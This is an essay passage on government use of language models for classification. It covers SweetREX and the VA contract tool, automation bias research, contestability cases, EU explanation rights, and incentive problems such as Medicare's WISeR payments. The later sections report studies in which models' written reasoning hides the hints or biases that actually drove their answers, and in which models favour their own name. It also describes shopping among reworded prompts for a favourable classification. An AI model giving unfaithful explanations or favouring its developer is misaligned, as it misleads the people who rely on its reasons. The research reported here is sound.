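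Some staff did check the tool's output. One HUD employee told the Washington Post that in a couple of places the tool had declared language to be outside the statute when "the AI read the language wrong". Review worked as it should here, at least in the sections this person read. Other employees told WIRED that the whole effort was redundant.

DOGE wrote in its slides that "Agency Policy and Legal Teams Make All The Decisions". A HUD spokesperson was more cautious, telling the Post that the intent was "not to replace the judgement, discretion and expertise of staff" but to add to the process. The spokesperson declined to say how many regulations were under review. Counting the recommendations that staff rejected would test either statement, but the released records contain no completed spreadsheet from which to count them.

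It is also unclear whether HUD changed any rule because of the tool. FedScoop reported in May 2026 that the records and the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules, did not show whether it had. HUD did not answer FedScoop's questions, and its public inventory of AI uses does not list SweetREX. When the plan became known in July 2025, the White House described it as early work that nobody had approved.

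A rule that HUD (2026) published in May 2026 illustrates the difficulty. It removed a requirement to send environmental assessments for projects of more than 200 dwelling units to a HUD environmental officer for review. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that one of HUD's reasons was that no statute required the extra review, and that HUD relied partly on this to put the rule into effect without first taking public comments. SweetREX produced findings of this kind, but HUD's lawyers could easily have reached this one without it, and there is no evidence that they used it.

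HUD has withheld more than 100 of the documents that Democracy Forward requested, citing an exemption that protects frank discussion among officials. It applied the exemption to AI prompts and to what it called "deliberative AI input". Harper, who writes on government secrecy for the Freedom of the Press Foundation, objects that HUD had no apparent precedent for this. One released slide contains only the title "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance", so outsiders cannot tell how hard it was for a regulation to get a YES. They would need to know this to judge the human review, because rejecting one recommendation in ten may be enough if the tool is usually right, but not if it was instructed to mark almost everything for deletion.

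### Contracts judged by their opening pages

DOGE used a cruder tool at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which President Trump had ordered to review all its contracts within 30 days. ProPublica, an investigative news organization, reported on the tool in June 2025. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, wrote it to have a language model label a contract "munchable", meaning fit to cancel, if it did not directly support patient care. This category came from policy rather than statute, but the review problem is the same.

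The program gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or roughly 2,500 words. ProPublica found that the model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands and a public database held the correct figures. The model labeled several contracts for internet service "munchable." It also gave that label to a contract for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients, after failing to extract any information about the contract. The explanation given was that there was no evidence the contract involved direct clinical support.

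Anyone who opened that contract would have found a passage calling the lifts critical safety devices, but the label and explanation alone would not have shown how little the model had read. Lavingia acknowledged mistakes but stressed that others would vet his list before any final decision, and said VA staff later corrected the contract values. GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* reports that the department canceled about 600 contracts, but does not tie each one to the tool.

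Lavingia's defense is reasonable for a first draft, but it can let errors through. The tool's builder tolerates errors because staff will check the results, and the staff may check lightly because they assume someone tested the tool before giving it to them.

### Experiments on people who check machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, a 1999 experiment with a simulated flight task, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found two forms of it. People with a computer aid that was usually right missed events it didn't point out. They also followed its wrong instructions when reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it. A caseworker makes the first kind of error if the draft doesn't mention boarders and so she never asks whether Ruth is one. She makes the second if she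 accepts the draft's statement that "they share food at home" even though receipts in the file contradict it.

Language models can have a similar effect on trained professionals. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, from 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases with diagnostic suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the suggestions. These doctors scored about 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for those whose suggestions were all sound. All 44 doctors had taken a course on using AI, but it evidently did not protect them from the bad suggestions. Because the comparison group received sound suggestions, the trial cannot show whether the misled doctors would have done better with no suggestions at all.

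Confidence may affect how carefully people review a model's output. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work. Those who trusted the AI more for a task reported thinking less critically about it, while those who trusted their own skills more reported thinking more critically. These self-reports may be wrong, but they suggest that review could weaken as models improve, because reviewers would see fewer errors and have less reason to expect them.

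Officials do not always follow a machine's recommendation. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, from 2020, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied staff who screened calls about possible child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The staff used a statistical tool, not a language model, and a technical fault had made it display wrong risk scores for some families. They were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had also heard the caller and could look at the family's records, so they could check the score against other information.

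Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested officials more directly in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). In three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, people followed advice from an algorithm no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. This counts against the idea that people are especially deferential to machines, but a caseworker who defers to software as she would to an experienced colleague may still be deferring too much.

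Adding a person can make the results worse. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the system at the task and to hurt when the system was better. Most of the experiments used older kinds of AI, but the pattern makes sense for any kind, because a reviewer who cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones will reverse some of the good ones.

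### Green's objection to oversight rules

Governments often require human oversight without asking whether it works. In a 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Some banned fully automated decisions, some required officials to keep their discretion, and others required oversight to be "meaningful". Green found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm and lets the agency and the vendor shift blame to the reviewer.

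Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm suits the decision and produce evidence that the proposed kind of oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case before the agency could use the system. Green was writing before agencies had tools like SweetREX, but his argument applies well to it. DOGE answered concerns about the tool by pointing to the staff's control over it, and the released records contain no test of whether staff could catch its mistakes.

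His argument is weaker against human review in general. The Allegheny County staff caught errors, and so did the HUD employee who knew the statute. Whether reviewers catch errors seems to depend on what they have to work with, which an agency can change.

### What a reviewer needs

Time is the easiest condition to check. An official who signs 200 drafts in four hours has 72 seconds for each, enough to read a short letter but not a case file. The time needed depends on the task. ACUS, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, considered using AI to find typographical errors and wrong cross-references in regulations. A reviewer can confirm one of these errors in a minute. Confirming that no statute requires a section of a regulation may take a morning, because the reviewer has to search for a statute that might not exist.

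Agencies often adopt AI because they lack the staff who would check its output. According to *USDOT Plans on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Write Regulations* (2026), the US Department of Transportation plans to draft rules with AI after losing 4,000 employees, more than 100 of them lawyers. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that the department also uses AI to sort public comments, and that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to classify comments as supporting or opposing a proposal.

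A reviewer also needs information that did not come from the model. Ruth's caseworker should have the letters and receipts, not just the model's note about them, and should know which documents the model did not read. A reviewer checking SweetREX's output would need to look beyond the statutes that a regulation cites, since the tool received only those and another law might require the section. It also helps if the reviewer forms a view before seeing the recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos used a simulated AI system to test designs that made people stop and think in this way. The designs reduced overreliance more than showing people an explanation did, although people liked the most effective ones least. An agency could reserve this method for refusals and for cases where rewording the file changes the model's answer.

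Authority means that the reviewer can change the model's answer without being penalized for it. The acting chairman in the humanities case had full authority on paper, yet he told a DOGE official that the decision was the official's. A caseworker has little authority in practice if she needs a supervisor's consent to reverse the model but not to approve its answer, or if her office counts reversals as delays. An office can require reasons for a reversal as long as it also requires them for an approval. A fairer version of HUD's form would have had staff write a sentence or two for either answer, and record separately what the statute requires and what the department should do.

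Finally, the agency needs a record of reversals, but an auditor cannot tell poor review from perfect review by the reversal rate alone. Suppose Ruth's agency receives 10,000 applications, the model gets 300 wrong, and reviewers change 100 of its answers. If 90 of those changes fix an error and 10 replace a correct answer with a wrong one, 220 wrong answers remain. The reversal rate is 1 percent, the same as if the model had made only 100 errors and the reviewers had fixed them all.

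The agency could measure how often reviewers catch the model's errors by planting some. It might slip 50 files with deliberately wrong recommendations into the reviewers' normal work and stop any bad decision before it reached an applicant. The planted errors should resemble the model's real ones, such as a shared refrigerator described as shared food, because a reviewer who notices a missing signature may still overlook those. If the reviewers caught 15 of the 50, they would be catching about 30 percent of such errors, give or take 13 points. The agency could also have a second caseworker decide a random sample of real files without seeing the model's answer, to estimate how many errors there are to catch.

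## Whether the person classified can contest the result

An agency that rechecks a random sample of its files may never check Ruth's. Ruth knows who buys her groceries, so she could spot a mistake that a trained reviewer would miss. Her options then depend on contestability, the practical ability of an affected person to learn the grounds for a classification and have it changed.

To contest a model's classification, Ruth has to learn that the agency used a model, how it read the rule and which facts it relied on. She then has to reach someone with the power to change the result. If she wins, the agency should also correct the same mistake in other people's cases, even if they never complained. Older systems in Arkansas, Houston and Australia, none of them language models, each failed at one or more of these steps.

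### Learning how the agency decided

Arkansas's Medicaid program pays for attendants who help disabled people with tasks such as dressing and bathing. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. The state switched to a formula in January 2016, according to *Court ordered information* by the Arkansas Department of Human Services. A nurse then entered answers about the person's condition, and ordinary scoring software placed the person in one of 23 groups, which determined the hours.

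Colin Lecher's *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018) describes how Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her help cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Nurses told people that the computer had made the decision, but they could not explain the decision. A lawsuit revealed that the vendor had installed a version of the formula that ignored problems with diabetes. Another error, in how the software handled cerebral palsy, had produced wrong results for hundreds of people. Dobbs knew that a computer had set her hours, but she could not have found either error from that alone.

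Seven recipients sued in January 2017, alleging that the formula had cut hours by an average of 43 percent. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in their favor that November (*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2017). In May 2018, trial judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the department had not given the public adequate notice before it started using the formula. The Associated Press (2018) reported that about 8,000 people were affected.

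Griffen ruled on how the department had adopted the formula, not on whether it was accurate or fair. The department could bring it back by following the state's procedure for making rules. Still, public notice gives patients' groups and doctors a chance to find errors before a formula cuts anyone's hours, while a letter to one patient comes too late for that.

### Checking the rule and the facts

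From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers partly with a statistical model from the software company SAS. The model compared the growth in a teacher's students' test scores with the state average, accounted for the margin of error, and sorted teachers into five ratings. A teacher who scored −2.01 got the lowest rating and one who scored −1.99 did not, although an expert witness saw no meaningful difference between them. The district could cite low scores as a reason not to renew a teacher's contract, and it aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

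The teachers had better procedural rights than most people classified by a computer. Texas law let them hear the evidence, cross-examine witnesses and argue their case before the school board. But SAS kept its code secret, even from the district, and the district never verified the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access than a teacher would get.

In his *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) for the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers the government had dismissed over drug tests. The controllers could question the laboratory's director but could not have their urine samples retested, because the samples no longer existed. An appeals court had overturned the dismissals. Smith concluded that the teachers likewise had "no meaningful way to ensure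 correct calculation" of their scores. He refused to dismiss their claim that the district had denied them due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure before the government takes away something like a job. He wrote that SAS could keep its secrets, but that the district could not then use the scores for such decisions.

He dismissed every other claim, including the argument that the scores were too unreliable a measure of teaching to be rational. The rationality test allows a government to use "blunt tools", so a person may have a right to check a calculation without having a right to a better method. Ruth has a stronger position on this point because Congress defined "household", and she can argue that the agency has misread the definition.

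The two sides settled in October 2017 (Education Week, 2017). According to the American Federation of Teachers, the union to which the Houston teachers belong, the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on the scores. The district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

### Reaching someone who can change the result

Australia's Robodebt scheme left people accused of having been overpaid welfare to correct the government's calculations themselves. The scheme began in 2015 and looked for overpayments from 2010–11 onward. The government took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26, and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later found that this was neither accurate nor lawful.

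Suppose a student received benefits and earned nothing from July to December, then went off benefits and earned A$26,000 working full time from January to June. Australia's tax year runs from July to June, so averaging her earnings gives A$1,000 for each of its 26 fortnights. She truthfully reported no income for the 13 fortnights on benefits, but the department's figures make it look as if she hid A$13,000. In an article for Austaxpolicy, an expert who reported to the commission explains that students were especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

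The department asked people to account for such differences, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they did not, the department could calculate a debt from the average. Social security law required the government to establish the debt, but in practice the recipient had to disprove it. In *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, Community Legal Centres Australia describes people who could not respond because of disability, disadvantage or distress. Private debt collectors pursued some people who had not paid.

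People who appealed could succeed, but they needed the confidence to doubt an official letter and the time to fight it. In *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Shorten, then the minister for government services, said that from 2016 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could overturn the department's decisions, had repeatedly questioned the legal basis for averaging.

After Griffen barred the formula, the federal Medicaid agency told Arkansas in an email that it "may not use nurse discretion" to set hours instead, as quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. The nurse who had seen the patient could therefore no longer change the result. Ruth would have the same problem if her caseworker agreed with her but could not override the model.

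### Correcting everyone else's case

In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Australian tribunal, ruled against the department's use of averaging. The department did not appeal. The Canberra Times, in *Like reading your own obituary*, reports the royal commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and went on averaging. An appeal would have taken the cases to the tribunal's second tier, where the rulings would have become public. By not appealing, the department kept the rulings from other people with the same kind of debt.

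The government gave up this position only in November 2019, when it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato was unlawful. According to the same court's 2021 judgment in a class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It agreed to refund the money, drop the remaining debts and pay A$112 million, including legal costs. In September 2025, it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

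The royal commission reported in July 2023. It had obtained more than 958,000 government documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle. A new Administrative Review Tribunal opened in October 2024, with a panel that can hear cases raising issues of wider importance. This should make it harder for a department to ignore a series of losses, though someone still has to bring the cases.

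Individual accountability took even longer. The commission had sealed a chapter that referred people for possible civil or criminal action, and it did not become public until March 2026. The World Socialist Web Site (2026) reports that the chapter named five officials and Scott Morrison, the former prime minister, who was social services minister in 2015. A referral is a request to investigate, not a finding of guilt.

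Houston's system made it hard to correct even one score. The district told teachers that changing one score would mean paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change every other teacher's score. In Arkansas, a few plaintiffs won an order that protected thousands of people, but the order did not ensure that the department complied. Davis reports in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes* that a week after the ruling, Griffen held the department in contempt for violating it.

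A benefits agency that uses a language model could do better with little extra work. If Ruth shows that the model wrongly inferred shared food from a shared refrigerator, the agency can search its records for other denials with similar wording and reopen them. It can do this only if it has kept the model's notes and recorded which version wrote each one.

### What the law entitles people to know

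Agencies normally make general rules in public and decide individual cases with notice and a hearing. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Danielle Citron argued that software had weakened both protections. The systems she discussed ran coded rules and were not language models. When programmers misstate a rule, they in effect make a new one without public comment, and the notices sent to the people it harms do not reveal it. In Colorado's benefits system, for example, programmers had entered more than 900 incorrect rules.

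She wanted each system to keep an audit trail of the rules and facts behind every decision, so that the agency could explain the decision to the person affected. Hearing officers would learn about automation bias and have to explain why they relied on a computer's output. She also objected that courts weigh the cost of extra procedure against only one person's stake. Examining software may cost far more than Ruth's $306 a month, but an error found in her case could help thousands of others, so courts should count that benefit too.

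An audit trail is harder to create for a language model. An agency can record the prompt, the documents, the model version and the output, but it cannot print a list of the rules the model followed, because there may be no such list. Agencies could at least record the legal interpretation they instructed the model to apply.

The EU's highest court has since decided how much a company must explain. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The assessment was a credit score, not the output of a language model. The company that produced the assessment told CK that it had weighted certain data about her equally, and sent her a score that suggested her credit was good.

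The court held on February 27, 2025 that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand them. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the interests case by case. Austria's general rule against access in such cases was therefore incompatible with EU law.

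The judgment goes further than Smith's in Houston because it requires an explanation even when there are trade secrets to protect. But the process can be slow. In October 2019 an Austrian court ordered the company to explain itself, and more than five years later CK was still trying to enforce that order.

This right applies to automated decisions under Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which after the SCHUFA judgment can include a score that a lender strongly relies on. It probably does not help someone whose caseworker used a model but really made the decision herself. Article 86 of the AI Act is broader in this respect. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in a decision based on its output and the main elements of that decision. The system must have one of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which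 include assessing eligibility for essential public benefits. The decision must also affect the person significantly, in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 86 has applied since August 2, 2026, the Act's general start date, but people probably cannot rely on it before December 2, 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed until then the rules that determine which Annex III systems are high-risk. Systems already in use by that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. An agency that installs its model in November 2027 might therefore owe applicants no explanation under Article 86 for almost three years.

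According to an AlgoSoc article, the new right will probably have limited practical effect because it overlaps with the older one and covers only high-risk systems. That seems too pessimistic for benefits cases, where a caseworker often signs the decision and the older right may not apply. BEUC, which represents Europe's consumer organizations, writes in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. The provision creating the new right requires "clear and meaningful explanations" but does not specify what they must contain.

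Federal SNAP regulations in the United States already give Ruth a right to a written reason for her denial. She has 90 days to request a hearing and can inspect her file before it takes place. The regulations do not require the agency to tell her that a model wrote the reason.

### Reasons that read well

A language model can give Ruth a reason in plain words and in her own language, which the Arkansas nurses could not. If the model writes that she and Carl "share food at home", she knows what to dispute. But a well-written reason can also discourage an appeal. Someone who might have suspected a mistake in an unexplained score may read three sensible paragraphs and conclude that she has no case.

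Several experiments from 2025 show that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favored a certain answer. When the models switched to the suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. A caseworker's note that Ruth and Carl are "probably a couple" might similarly influence a model without appearing in its reasons.

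Katie Matton and colleagues tested models' explanations more directly in *Walk the Talk?* (2025). They changed individual details in a question, such as a person's identity, and compared the details that altered the answer with those the model cited in its explanation. Some explanations hid the influence of social bias, and some misstated which medical evidence had affected the answer.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for contradictions by asking models whether one thing was greater than another and then, separately, the reverse. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong at least once, yet it may give a good argument for each answer. GPT-4o mini showed a pattern of such contradictions on 13 percent of question pairs, compared with 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The better models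 rarely contradicted themselves, but this does not show that they would have disclosed a hint.

The same problem arose in law when Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested models on split appeals, and the models produced sound arguments for opposite results. If the model in Ruth's case can produce sound arguments for both "one household" and "two", she cannot learn why she lost from the argument she receives.

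A 2026 study by Bessis and colleagues is less direct. They found that the order of the evidence affected GPT-5.2's ratings of guilt, but they did not study its explanations. An explanation that discussed only the content of the evidence would leave out the effect of its order.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a more encouraging result in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a clue was too complicated for a model to use without working through it in writing, the written reasoning almost always revealed its use. By the same logic, a model that has to count Ruth's meals from a month of receipts will probably show its count, but a foreign surname can affect the result without appearing in the reasoning, because the model doesn't need to work anything out to be influenced by it. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments,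 and the reasoning of newer ones may reveal more, but an agency would have to test that on its own files.

Unfaithful reasons do less damage at a hearing, where Ruth only has to show how she handles food. They matter more when she decides whether to appeal and what evidence to bring, and they can conceal discrimination entirely. They may also fail to meet the EU court's demand for the principles "actually applied", though that judgment did not concern a language model.

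### A notice Ruth could use

Suppose the agency reads "customarily" as more than half of meals, and the model has again mistaken a shared refrigerator for shared food. The agency could write to Ruth that her household's income is too high. This would follow from the classification, but it would not tell her that the dispute is about groceries. A more useful notice might read like this:

| What Ruth needs to know | What the notice could tell her |
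|---|---|
| The classification | We counted you and Carl as one household. His wages of $2,400 a month put you over the limit of $2,345 for two people. |
| The reading of the rule | Roommates are one household if they buy and cook food together for more than half of their meals at home over 30 days. |
| The facts and their source | We concluded that you share most meals because your form says that you share a refrigerator. We have no other evidence about your meals. |
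| What would change the result | If you share half of your meals or fewer, you are a household of one. You would receive $306 a month if you meet the other conditions. |
| The role of the model | A language model read your form and drafted this finding. A caseworker reviewed the form and approved the finding. |
| What to do next | Call the caseworker named below, who can change this decision, or request a hearing within 90 days. You may send a statement about how you buy and cook food. |

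The row about facts would help before the letter went out, because a caseworker who had to write that a shared refrigerator was the only evidence would probably see that it proved nothing about meals. The agency also avoids Robodebt's reversed burden of proof, because in the notice it admits how little it knows and does not tell Ruth to produce receipts that she may have thrown away.

The agency should check whether the fact stated in the notice affected the result. It could run Ruth's file 20 times with the sentence about the refrigerator and 20 times without it. If the model answers "one household" 18 times with the sentence and 3 times without it, the notice probably gives the real reason. If the counts are 18 and 17, something else drove the result, and an official should decide the case without the model's draft. The agency could test the effect of Ruth's surname in the same way, which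 she could not do herself.

Some applicants will lie about their meals once they learn the threshold from the notice. But Kansas already publishes its threshold, and an agency can ask questions or check a doubtful statement. Hiding the rule would mostly hurt honest applicants who don't know that cooking separately matters.

The promise in the fourth row has to bind the agency, whatever the model outputs next. If Ruth shows that she shares only three dinners a week, she has met the condition the agency set, and it should pay her. A caseworker should not feed her statement back into the model and send her a new reason for the same denial.

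## Whether the classification favours whoever controls the model

Ruth's state may soon have to pay part of her benefits, so the agency that classifies her has a stake in the result. A company that decides whether its own product is high-risk has a larger stake. A classification is self-serving if it favours, deliberately or not, whoever runs, pays for or built the classifier.

Whoever runs a language model can bias its classification by wording the question to get a convenient answer. A contract can also create bias if it rewards the company doing the classifying for only one of the answers. The model itself may be biased toward its developer, even when nobody using it wants that.

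### A company that classifies its own product

Article 6 of the EU's AI Act lets the provider of a system with a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, conclude that it is not high-risk after all. The system must pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must fit one of four descriptions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
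- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews the result.
- It only prepares for an assessment.

None of these exempts a system that profiles people.

No official has to approve the provider's conclusion. The provider must document its assessment before it puts the system on the market, and give that documentation to a national authority on request. It must also register the system in an EU database, most of which is public. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping registration for systems that providers consider exempt, but the AI Omnibus, the amending regulation in force since July 2026, kept it. These duties will not apply until December 2027, when the postponed classification rules take effect.

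An authority that doubts the provider's classification can evaluate the system and order the provider to comply. It can also fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. An honest mistake and a deliberate misclassification can produce the same document, so an authority would need to know how the provider reached its answer to tell them apart.

A language model makes it harder to see whether a classification favours whoever controls the model. The provider describes its own product, and small choices of wording can decide the case. "Ranks applicants by likely reliability" describes profiling, while "organizes information for recruiters" sounds like preparation, yet both could refer to the same software. Officials who use a model have the same power because they word the question. Fox's use of the words "at all" strongly influenced how the humanities grants were labelled,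 and DOGE included its own views on economic burdens in the criteria for deleting housing rules.

### Asking again

Suppose a system really is high-risk, but a model returns "not high-risk" for 20 percent of the reasonable ways to describe it. A provider that asks once has a 20 percent chance of getting the wrong answer it would like. If each rewording is an independent attempt, the chance of getting that answer at least once in ten attempts is:

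```
1 − 0.8^10 = 0.893, or about 89 percent
```

Three attempts already give 49 percent. The provider can then put the favorable answer in its file and discard the rest.

Asking the model ten times is good practice if the provider reports all ten answers. If each reply has the same 20 percent chance of being "not high-risk", at least six of the ten will be "not high-risk" only about 0.6 percent of the time. The queries are identical in both cases, so the difference between 0.6 and 89 percent comes entirely from what the provider does with the replies.

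The attempts may not be independent. At the other extreme, the model might misjudge the same fifth of systems however they are described. Repeated attempts would then gain the provider nothing, because rewording would never change the model's answer about a given system. Real models probably fall between the two extremes, since rewording changed some of the decisions in Priest's experiment with consumer complaints, but far from all of them.

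The calculation also assumes that the provider rewords at random. A provider could do better than 89 percent by reading each reply, finding the fact that counted against it and leaving that fact out next time. It can also switch models. In the test of compliance documents, o3 mini was far more lenient than the experts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was somewhat stricter.

A company can ask a chatbot the same legal question ten times for almost no money, and an outsider may never learn of the first nine replies. Companies could always shop for a convenient legal opinion, but ten law firms would be expensive, and each would have a reputation to protect. Rewording the description of a system is often legitimate. The first version may have wrongly implied that the software rejects applicants by itself, when a recruiter reads every application. Someone who saw only the final description could not tell whether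 the provider had corrected a mistake or left out a fact. The Act requires the provider to document its assessment, but does not expressly require it to keep the answers it discarded.

### Medicare pays for refusals

Medicare, the US health insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, covers only treatment that is "reasonable and necessary". Since January 2026, six technology companies have applied that category, and the more detailed rules under it, to certain treatments in six states through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. The treatments include knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis and implanted nerve stimulators. A doctor can ask the company for approval in advance, or treat the patient first and have the company review the bill before Medicare pays it.

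The *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, sets out how the companies are paid. CMS starts with the average amount Medicare spends on the treatment in the area and reduces it by the share of claims Medicare was already refusing as medically unnecessary in 2025. The company can receive 25 percent of the remainder for each qualifying refusal, adjusted for the quality of its work, and nothing for an approval. If the average is $4,000 and Medicare was already refusing 10 percent of claims, a refusal is worth $4,000 × 0.90 × 0.25, or $900, before the quality adjustment. Medicare instead reimburses its ordinary contractors for the cost of their reviews, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026).

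CMS invited the companies to use AI, but it is unclear whether any of them uses a language model to assess requests. In March 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for records on the program. Cohen (2026) described about 1,000 pages of these records that September in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* and wrote that little is known about the companies' AI. WISeR is therefore evidence about the payment arrangement, which would create the same incentive with any kind of software.

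CMS replies that companies earn money only by reducing wasteful care. Its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists the safeguards. A licensed clinician must review every refusal, and CMS audits the decisions. A company earns nothing from a refusal that a doctor overturns by resubmitting the request or appealing. It also bears the cost of processing resubmissions, which gives it a reason to decide correctly the first time.

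The clinician requirement follows the sensible principle that software may approve a request but may not refuse one on its own. But the company supplies the clinician and earns more when the clinician agrees with a refusal.

The audits affect pay through a quality score. EFF found in the records that low scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 percent, but the reduction applies to all of a company's payments. Suppose a company earns $900,000 from 1,000 justified refusals worth $900 each. It then adds 200 unjustified ones, and doctors overturn half of them. The remaining 100 raise its earnings to $990,000. If its score falls, a 10 percent cut would leave it with $891,000, less than the $900,000 it would have earned without the unjustified refusals, while a 5 percent cut would leave it with $940,500, which is more. (These figures ignore the cost of handling resubmissions.) A company that already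 has the lowest score has nothing more to lose from the adjustment, although CMS can also withhold payments or remove it from the program.

Appeals catch fewer errors than the rule suggests. A doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as she likes, but to use Medicare's formal appeals process she must first treat the patient, submit a bill and have it refused. If the patient gives up after the first refusal letter, no bill is submitted and the company keeps its $900. CMS says the company gets one payment per patient and treatment. But under its guide, a request made more than 120 days after the first decision counts as new, so a company could apparently earn a second payment by refusing the same patient again.

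The records show many refusals, but not how many were wrong. According to EFF, two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one, Virtix Health, refused more than it approved. CMS put some of these treatments on the list because it suspects overuse, and a company may also refuse a request because the paperwork is incomplete. In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, Hanson quotes a March 17 letter in which CMS told Virtix that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the program's guidance. Hanson also notes that the letters CMS sent to four of the companies do not establish that anyone lost necessary care.

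Innovaccer, which handles Ohio, told CMS about a month before the launch that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request until it was. It would have earned nothing from those approvals, so the plan counts against the idea that the companies refuse whenever they can. Payment may still influence a finished system.

Doctors have a financial interest too, since Medicare pays them for treating people, and CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* points to doctors who abuse the program with expensive treatments that may not help. That is a good reason to check their requests, but not to give the checker the opposite interest, because a patient with an ordinary case then depends on the two biases happening to cancel out.

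Ruth's agency faces a milder version of this incentive, because the error rate that may soon affect its state's share of SNAP costs does not count wrongful refusals. If the agency chose a model because it lowered that rate, the model might refuse applicants whose eligibility is unclear, even if nobody had asked for strictness.

### Models and their makers

A model could also favour the company that built it. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, looked for such a bias by giving models two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, such as "peace" and "war". The model had to write one of the names beside each word. On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 paired pleasant words with their own name and unpleasant words with the rival's for 87 to 98 percent of the words. Chance would give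 50 percent.

GPT-4o showed almost no preference when the researchers used it through the API, the interface that programs use to send requests to a model. The website adds an instruction that begins "You are ChatGPT", and the API version had none. Adding a similar line restored the preference. When the researchers instead told GPT-4o that it was Gemini or Claude, it matched the pleasant words with that rival almost every time. The effect also appeared with an invented model name, Kingo.

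The models' preference therefore depended on the identity given in the prompt, whether or not it was true. Matching words is very different from applying a law, but the researchers also report effects when models evaluated job candidates and AI technologies. An agency could easily leave the model's name out of its instructions, but that may not help if the model learned its identity in training.

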